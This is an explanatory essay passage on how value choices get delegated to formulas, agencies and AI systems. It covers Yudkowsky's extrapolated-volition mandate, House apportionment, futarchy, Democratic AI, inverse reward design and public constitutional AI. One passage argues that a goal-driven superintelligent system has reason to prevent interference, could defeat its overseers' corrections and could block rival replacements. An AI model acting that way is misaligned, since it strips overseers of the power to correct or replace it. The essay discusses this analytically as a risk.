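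People can examine a genie's work between commands and decide whether to give it another, so they have some opportunity to apply the tests. Bostrom warns against overstating the difference between a genie and a sovereign, since a genie also has to interpret its commands. A genie ordered to end hunger would have almost as much to decide as a sovereign, and people might not learn how it had interpreted the order until it had finished.

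Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had proposed a mandate for a system of the sovereign type in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It would not simply do what people ask. His basic example is Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but a friend knows that the diamond is in box B. The friend serves Fred's wishes better by giving him box B. Yudkowsky wanted to extend this to everyone and to much harder questions:

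1. The system predicts what each person would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.
2. It estimates how uncertain these predictions are and how far each person's predicted wishes contradict one another.
3. It acts where the predicted wishes of different people strongly agree. Steering the world towards a narrow outcome takes more agreement than steering it towards a broad one, and preventing an action takes less agreement than approving it.
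4. The predicted wishes also determine what should replace this first system, if anything should.

This would repair some faults of ordinary mandates. The town's voters didn't know who was in the queue for flats, and the system could estimate how they would have weighed waiting time if they had known. It would also avoid forcing a budget on the three blocs while they still disagreed. But leaving things alone would keep the present hospital waits, which is the outcome Bloc C wanted.

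In Dworkin's terms, the system would seem to have only weak discretion, because it has a standard for every question, even if applying it takes extraordinary judgment. By Hoadly's reasoning, the system would be an absolute ruler. Both descriptions can be correct, because a standard may bind an interpreter even if nobody else can apply it.

The first difficulty would be checking whether the system had read its mandate correctly. Fred can open both boxes afterwards, and the players in Hart's fog would have known that the scorer was lying if they had seen the batsman standing still. But nobody could look up what eight billion people would want after centuries of further thought. Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain a predicted wish to the person as they are now. When the distance is great, protests stop being evidence of a mistake, because a correct reading might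 provoke the same protests.

Overturning a reading might be impossible. A system that pursues a goal has reason to prevent interference, and one much more capable than its overseers could succeed. Its designers might try to make it accept corrections, but every correction would replace what humanity would want on reflection with some living group's present opinion, which Yudkowsky was trying to avoid. A replacement system would need comparable abilities, and the first system might prevent any such rival from existing. In the inspection formula, p would be close to zero and c would be prohibitively high.

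Hoadly's lawgiver is also absent here, because this mandate comes from the people humanity would become with more knowledge and time. Those people don't exist, so they can never say that the system has got them wrong.

The standard is also incomplete. Someone who hears the case for a religion before the case against it may end up with different convictions from someone who hears them in the reverse order. The system therefore needs rules for the order in which people hear arguments, how long they think, and whose wishes count. Yudkowsky wanted people's predicted wishes to determine the method of prediction too, but the programmers must supply an initial method before the system can predict anything. If different initial methods lead to different results, the programmers have strong discretion over the most important choice in the design.

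Yudkowsky argues for accepting such a powerful interpreter because the alternatives are worse. Somebody has to give a superintelligent system its goal. Programmers who put in their own values would rule everyone else, and humanity might be stuck with their mistakes. A system that enforced current majority opinion could also lock in mistakes. If built in 1700, it would probably have protected slavery. A system that predicted what people would want on reflection would leave room for moral progress. It would also count everyone's wishes, which would give rival groups less reason to fight over who builds it. Its rule might be temporary, because people might, on reflection, want it to hand back control.

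His supporters can add that any superintelligent sovereign would fail the four tests, whatever its goal. The tests are therefore a reason not to build one, but not a reason to prefer another goal if somebody is going to build one anyway. People do sometimes accept decisions they can't check. A patient under anaesthetic can't see, reverse or reassign what her surgeon does, but she has assurances of a kind that nobody could offer humanity about the first superintelligent sovereign. She could choose the surgeon on the record of earlier operations, other surgeons can review the work, and she will wake up in a few hours.

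How reliable the system would have to be depends on what happens without it. Let V be the value of a faithful reading, D the damage from an unfaithful one that nobody can reverse, and S the value of staying with systems that people can correct. If q is the chance that the reading is faithful, handing over control is better when:

q × V − (1 − q) × D > S, which means q > (S + D) / (V + D)

With V at 100, D at 1,000 and S at 20, the chance of a faithful reading has to be above 93 percent. If waiting would probably leave people under a much worse machine built by someone else, so that S is −500, a 46 percent chance is enough. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the decision depends on what happens if people wait. Someone who believes that humanity can safely wait should demand near certainty, especially as waiting keeps open the option of handing over control later, while someone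 who expects a worse sovereign should accept far less. Neither can measure q with any confidence, because that would require an independent view of whether the reading is faithful.

Yudkowsky himself later advised against attempting this with the first advanced AI. He thought developers should start with systems that carry out limited tasks under human direction, which are much closer to Bostrom's genie.

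## Ways to limit what the translator decides

A town that lacks the resources to check its translator can try to leave the translator less to decide. It can put more of the formula into the mandate, or it can let the translator write the formula but refer particular choices to voters, their representatives or a court.

### A formula in the statute

A legislature can enact the objective function itself. Congress did this for the House of Representatives, whose 435 seats the 50 states share according to population. The U.S. Code requires "the method of equal proportions", which Congress adopted in 1941. Its aim, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *How Apportionment is Calculated* (2021), is to minimize the percentage differences between states in the number of people per representative. Every state gets one seat. The other 385 go out one at a time, each to the state with the highest priority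 value:

priority value = P / √(n × (n − 1))

Here P is the state's population and n is the number of seats it would have if it won this one. A state's value falls with each seat it wins, so the others catch up.

After the 1990 census, Montana had 803,655 people for this purpose and Washington had 4,887,941. An alternative formula, the Dean method, minimizes differences in the number of people instead of percentages. It divides P by 2n(n − 1)/(2n − 1). The two formulas rank the states' claims differently:

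| Formula | Montana's claim to a second seat | Washington's claim to a ninth seat | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal proportions | 568,270 | 576,049 | Washington |
| Dean | 602,741 | 577,049 | Montana |

Washington got its ninth seat, and Montana dropped from two seats to one. Montana's single district then had 260,550 more people than Washington's average district, or 48 percent more. If the seat had gone to Montana, Washington's districts would have been larger by 209,165 people, or 52 percent. Giving Montana the seat would have narrowed the gap in people but widened it in percentage terms, so the two formulas make districts "as equal as possible" in different senses. Montana sued for the Dean method, as Macmillan's *Which Divisor Method Is Best?* recounts. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Montana in 1992 and left the choice of formula to Congress. The Congressional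 Research Service's *The House of Representatives Apportionment Formula* (2010) lists at least five alternatives to the current one.

An enacted formula leaves the agency no weights to set, but officials still choose some of the data. Congress set the formula for dividing House seats among the states, but the Commerce Department decided to count military personnel overseas as residents of their home states in the 1990 census. That decision moved a seat from Massachusetts to Washington, giving Washington its ninth, and the Supreme Court allowed it.

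Few goals suit a formula fixed by statute. In this case, the Constitution had already specified what to measure, a census measures it, and each reading of "equal" corresponds to a known formula. There is no similar set of formulas for "need". Statutes are also slow to correct. The British government abandoned its calculated exam grades four days after students received them, which it could hardly have done if an Act of Parliament had fixed the formula.

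### Voting on the measure and betting on the policy

Legislators could define only what counts as success and leave the choice of policy to a market. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in 2000 and called it *futarchy*. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy when speculators' bets clearly implied that it would raise that measure.

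Suppose a town's welfare measure runs from 0 to 100, and someone proposes building 500 flats. One market sells an asset that will pay a dollar for each point on the measure in ten years, but only if the town builds the flats. A second market sells the same asset, but it pays only if the town doesn't build them. Once the town decides, the market whose condition wasn't met cancels its trades and returns the money. If the price is 62 dollars in the first market and 58 in the second, traders expect the flats to add four points, so the town builds them. Anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by trading to correct it.

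Hanson argues that democracies fail largely because they don't use available information, and that even a rough measure can tell a rich, happy country from a poor, miserable one. Representatives could therefore start with something like national income and refine it. A rough measure is plausibly enough for policies that make a whole country better or worse off. It doesn't help the housing office choose between a family in great need and one that has waited eight years, because that choice depends on exactly how much waiting counts relative to need.

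Under futarchy, representatives would choose the measures and weights, but statisticians would still decide details such as how to count unpaid care or adjust for prices. Traders earn money by predicting the measure, so a policy that improves only the number would command as high a price as one that improves people's lives. Representatives would have to keep revising the measure to prevent this, and each revision would disrupt existing bets. If an asset pays according to the definition in force ten years later, traders have to predict elections as well as the effects of policies. If it pays according to the original definition, market prices will keep favoring policies that serve a goal representatives have given up.

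Since 2023, a cryptocurrency organization called MetaDAO has used such markets to approve proposals, with the price of its own token as the measure. Its members obviously share an interest in that price. The region's three blocs of voters have no shared measure like this, so they would have to settle their dispute over taxes, services and hospital waits before anyone could place a bet.

### Voting on results

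Developers can also skip the stated goal and train a system to produce results that people vote for. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment with this approach at the AI laboratory DeepMind, using a game for four players. One player received 10 coins every round, and the other three each received the same amount, which was 10 or fewer. Players chose how many coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a rule then divided it among them.

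Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins and each of the others puts in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The researchers compared their system with three standard rules for dividing it:

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

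The third rule rewards sacrifice, but the richer player loses half of the coins they put in and may stop contributing, which leaves less for everyone.

To find a more popular rule, the researchers trained neural networks to play and vote like people, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won these simulated players' votes. New groups of people played ten rounds under the resulting rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for money. The researchers used the new data to improve the simulated players and repeated the cycle.

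The final rule won 66.2 percent of votes against equal shares, 60.8 percent against shares in proportion to coins, and 54.5 percent against shares in proportion to sacrifice. Like the last of these, it mostly rewarded sacrifice, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It had no reliable advantage over shares in proportion to sacrifice when the starting amounts were most unequal. It also beat human referees whom the researchers trained for about an hour and paid for each vote they won. The three main experiments had 4,776 participants, all online workers in Britain and the United States.

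Nobody had to define fairness for the system, but Koster and colleagues still made other design decisions. They let the rule divide the shared fund but not change how many coins each player started with. In every unequal group, they put three poorer players with one richer one, and they trained the system to win as many votes as possible. They acknowledge that such a system could favour a majority at a minority's expense and suggest adding protections to its objective, but somebody would have to write those protections and choose their weight.

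Voters can also rarely try a real policy before they vote on it. Players can compare two rules after twenty rounds, but a town would need years to learn what a housing formula does. The organizers would have to decide whether to let all residents vote, though most will never apply for a flat, or only the applicants, who have an interest in their own place on the list. Koster and colleagues present the method as a way to develop policies that elected officials would still be responsible for carrying out, and they reject the idea that it supports government by AI.

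Koster and several colleagues returned to the approach in 2024 with a game about sustaining a common resource. They again chose the goal themselves, this time training the system to maximize the players' total return. They then studied what the system did and wrote a simpler rule that people could follow. The rule performed about as well as the system, and players liked it better. A designer can therefore use a trained system to find a rule and then let voters debate the rule itself.

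### Letting participants change the objective

Votes on results don't show why people prefer them. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, propose asking participants directly how much they care about aims other than their own share. Their main example is inequality. Each person's value is:

value = own benefit − a × (average amount by which others are ahead) − b × (average amount by which others are behind)

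Participants supply a and b, and the system maximizes the sum of everyone's values.

Suppose two villages share a mobile clinic. A full week of it is worth 10 points to the first village and 8 to the second, and part of a week is worth proportionally less. A system that maximizes total benefit sends the clinic to the first village all week. Now suppose each village sets a at 0.1 and b at 0.05. The same schedule is then worth 9.5 to the first village and −1 to the second, a total of 8.5. If the first village instead has the clinic for four ninths of the week and the second has it for the rest, each gets 4.44 points and nothing is deducted for inequality. The total is then 8.89, so the system chooses the split.

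With a mild dislike of inequality, total clinic benefit falls by only 11 percent, but the first village loses more than half of what it had. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. The relative loss in total benefit grows at most in proportion to how much people dislike inequality, however many people take part, but the worst loss to one person can grow with the number of participants.

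The method lets the people affected decide part of the weighting. The designer still lists the aims they may choose from, sets the form of the equation and decides to add everyone's values with equal weight. Participants can also gain by answering dishonestly. If the second village didn't mind being behind, truthful answers would leave it with no clinic, but by claiming to mind it would get five ninths of the week. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to elicit honest answers. Their results are theorems, and they haven't shown how real participants would answer the questions.

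### Several teams, one mandate

A town could have several teams independently translate the same mandate, then take the cases where their systems disagree back to the elected council. This way, the town would not have to try to specify everything in advance.

Companies and agencies already catch errors by having people write the same program separately and comparing the results. For the 2020 census, U.S. Census Bureau employees separately coded the formula for allocating House seats in four kinds of software, and others compared the output. Because the statute gives the whole formula, any difference would have been a mistake. When a mandate is incomplete, results can also differ because teams filled a gap in different but lawful ways, and the council needs to hear about those gaps.

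Suppose three teams each write a program for the town's 100 flats, and all three run on the same applicants. Sixty-two households appear on every list. Another 36 appear on two lists and 42 on only one, which leaves 78 households competing for the last 38 flats. The council shouldn't choose among them by name, because that would invite favouritism. The teams can instead change one choice at a time and count how many flats change hands:

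| Choice on which the teams differed | Flats that change hands |
|---|---|
| Whether having no home outranks crowding | 24 |
| Whether a full waiting score takes ten years or twenty | 11 |
| Whether the office fills district flats or open flats first | 5 |
| Whether rent burden uses monthly or yearly figures | 1 |

(The effects overlap, so the numbers don't add up to 38.) The council could vote on the first three and let the office settle the last, after checking that it isn't unfair to seasonal workers. Councillors would answer a few questions in ordinary language, knowing how many families each answer affects, and wouldn't have to design a formula.

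The office could avoid those questions by rewriting the mandate until all the teams interpret it the same way, or by telling them which interpretation to use. In either case, the office would still be making the choice, and it would be hidden from the council.

Comparing the work of several teams reveals only the choices they make differently. If four in five programmers would read a phrase one way and the rest another, three teams will all read it the same way 52 percent of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), and ten teams will do so 11 percent of the time. These figures hold only if the teams choose independently, but people with the same training often make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.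 In the bankruptcy experiment, every team without a law student missed the same ambiguity.

Worse, if the office has no records of danger at home, every housing team's program would probably leave it out. The teams' lists would then match, and the council would never learn of the omission. Teams that include social workers or former applicants are more likely to notice it, so whoever chooses the teams influences which questions reach the council. Language models could write dozens of versions for much less than three human teams would cost, but models trained on similar data may also leave out the same things.

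### Treating the formula as evidence

Teams can look for gaps before a system runs, but some gaps only appear when an unexpected case arises. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a system treat its written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted, and take into account the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps that contain grass and dirt paths, but she doesn't think of lava, so her formula includes no penalty for it. A robot that follows the formula literally may drive into lava. The proposed robot infers that almost any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so it does not treat the missing penalty as evidence about whether lava is safe.

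The method assumes that designers tend to choose formulas that work well in their tests:

probability of writing a formula, given the true goal ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the tests)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β represents how skilled the designer is. The system uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each possible goal is, given the formula the designer wrote. If two goals would have made the same formula equally successful in the tests, the formula gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

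Uncertainty makes no difference if the system averages over the possible goals. Suppose crossing lava would save two steps, and the robot assigns equal probability to lava having a value of −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it plan for the worst possibility instead, and it took the longer route. In simulations on small grids, robots that planned this way were much less likely to enter lava than robots that followed the formula literally. The approach worked less well when a program first had to classify the terrain as grass, dirt or target, because the program could mistake lava for the target.

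A housing office can make Alice's mistake. Suppose it tests a formula on last year's applicants, none of whom reported violence at home, and the formula gives no points for violence. This year a woman applies because her husband beats her. A system that applies the formula literally ranks her by her rent. A system that took the tests into account would infer that any number of points for violence would have produced the same list last year, so the missing points don't reflect a decision by the office.

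Deciding what the system should do next is harder. Planning for the worst also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold that Alice never mentioned, and a cautious housing program might push every unusual applicant down the list. Asking the designer would be better, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left follow-up questions for later work. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the system ask the designer to choose among candidate reward functions, selecting questions to reveal as much as possible. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate formula for each test situation and infers the goal behind all of them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still assumes that the true objective is too complex to write down exactly, so the system optimizes a proxy.

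These methods can correct an oversight more easily than a consistent bias. The original model treats designers' mistakes as random, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest systematic mistakes as a subject for future research. An office that always measures need by rent burden, because it has good rent data, makes the same mistake in every test, so the system would reasonably infer that the office cares about rent burden. The system also can't infer a goal that isn't on its list of possible goals.

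Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare objectives to contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* to explain why such gaps will always exist. People who draft contracts can't foresee everything, careful drafting costs money, and courts can't verify every fact. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately, because they expect to renegotiate or want a judge with better information to fill it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" for similar reasons.

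Incomplete contracts work because law and custom supply what the text omits. Someone paid only to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, because she expects a penalty or at least disapproval if she breaks it. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, she may decide that people would forgive her for breaking it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need a similar ability to predict what a community would condemn, since no list of norms could cover every case.

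That ability would help a system handle oversights but could mislead it about a mandate, because people often vote to change existing customs. Suppose a town has always given flats to long-standing residents, then votes to put need first. A system that filled gaps from local custom could restore the old preference. It would also have to decide whose customs to follow.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on economics to warn about weights. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Likewise, a designer who can measure only part of a goal may do better to give that part less weight than to pursue it as hard as the data allow, though there is no formula for how much less.

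In all these methods, the system learns from its designer, who in a public program is the translator. The council gets a choice back only if the system sends its questions to the council, and someone still has to set how uncertain the system must be before it sends one.

### A ratified constitution and a court

The legal scholar Abiri argues in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) that a company can't give an AI constitution democratic authority by writing it well. He proposes that the public help write a constitution for its jurisdiction, and that developers be required to train every sufficiently powerful language model on it, whether the model is for government or private use.

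Abiri borrows an "hourglass" procedure from scholars of constitution-making:

1. Schools and public campaigns teach people about AI.
2. Members of the public propose ideas at hearings and online.
3. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and representatives of affected groups writes the text, largely out of public view, so that they can bargain and compromise.
4. The public or an elected body debates the draft and votes on it.

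Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiments did not end with a public vote on the drafted text. Even with such a vote, the drafters would keep a great deal of power. Voters can reject a text that most of them dislike, but a yes-or-no vote can't show whether they wanted a different balance between helpfulness and safety.

A special court would then interpret the constitution. Someone who believed a model had violated it could sue, and the court would publish its decision and reasons. Abiri's example is a lending system that refuses qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. The court's rulings would join a public collection of precedents, which developers would use to train later models. A model could also cite the closest precedents when explaining a decision.

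This would answer some questions that a general principle leaves open, and critics could argue that a precedent was wrong or didn't apply. But Abiri accepts that developers can't constantly retrain models already in use, so most rulings would affect only later models. A court that decided 200 cases a year would also review only a tiny fraction of a chatbot's conversations. In the rest, the model would have to judge which precedent applied.

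Regulators could fine developers who ignored the constitution or protect those who followed it from some lawsuits. Independent auditors would test the models. Abiri does not resolve two large difficulties. Global companies may refuse to train a separate model for each country, especially the small ones, and American courts might treat compulsory training as forcing a company to speak. He calls the proposal a thought experiment and assumes that constitutional training works as its developers claim.

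An expiry date, like the one on the emergency change to the donor-lung score, would limit the drafters and the court further. If a council needs eight votes to do anything, supporters of an expiring formula need eight votes to keep it, whereas critics of an ordinary formula need eight votes to replace it. Expiry therefore makes it easier to overturn a translator's reading, which was one of the tests for whether the translator had become sovereign. It also gives power to whoever decides what happens on expiry, because if the old rule returns automatically, people who prefer it can get it back without acting.

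### Which choices go back to voters

The remedies return different parts of the decision, and most need a translator to set them up.

| Remedy | What voters or their representatives decide | What others still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in the statute | Measures, weights and limits | Some of the data |
| Futarchy | The measure of welfare | Statistical details; traders' forecasts determine the policy |
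| Training on votes | Which of the results on offer they prefer | The options, the electorate and the voting rule |
| Participants' own weights | How much each listed aim matters to them | The list of aims and how to combine the answers |
| Several teams | Choices on which the teams disagree | Choices that all the teams make alike |
| Formula as evidence | Answers to the system's questions, if it asks them | Which doubts lead to a question |
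| Ratified constitution and court | Whether to accept the final text | The draft, the rulings and most applications |

For the 100 flats, using several teams would probably be the best use of the council's money. The mandate is too vague to enact as a formula, and wrong allocations are too serious for the council to learn by trial and error. Once the council had seen the disputed choices, it could write its answers into the rules, including how many months of waiting offset a given difference in need. Chatbots handle too many kinds of request for such specific rules, so a ratified text and published precedents suit them better, even though they leave more decisions to the model.

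All of these remedies require elected officials to make choices that they may have delegated in order to avoid. Vague wording helps a law pass, as He and colleagues point out. The political scientist Morris Fiorina argued in 1982 that legislators also delegate to shift the blame for unpopular results to an agency. Some have better motives, such as leaving room for circumstances nobody can foresee, but the effect on the remedy is the same. A council that must choose whether crowding or homelessness comes first will disappoint one group of families. It can instead tell the office to "give due weight to both", but then the teams will again have to set the priority themselves.

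A procedure can make that reply harder by offering fixed options and a deadline. Congress used a similar procedure to close military bases, when almost every member wanted the closures to happen in someone else's district. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list, and the closures went ahead unless Congress voted down the whole list within 45 days, which it never did. Members could object to losing their own base without stopping the program, but the commission chose the bases. If the town's formula took effect unless the council rejected it within 60 days, the council would have a veto, but the office would usually choose the weights.
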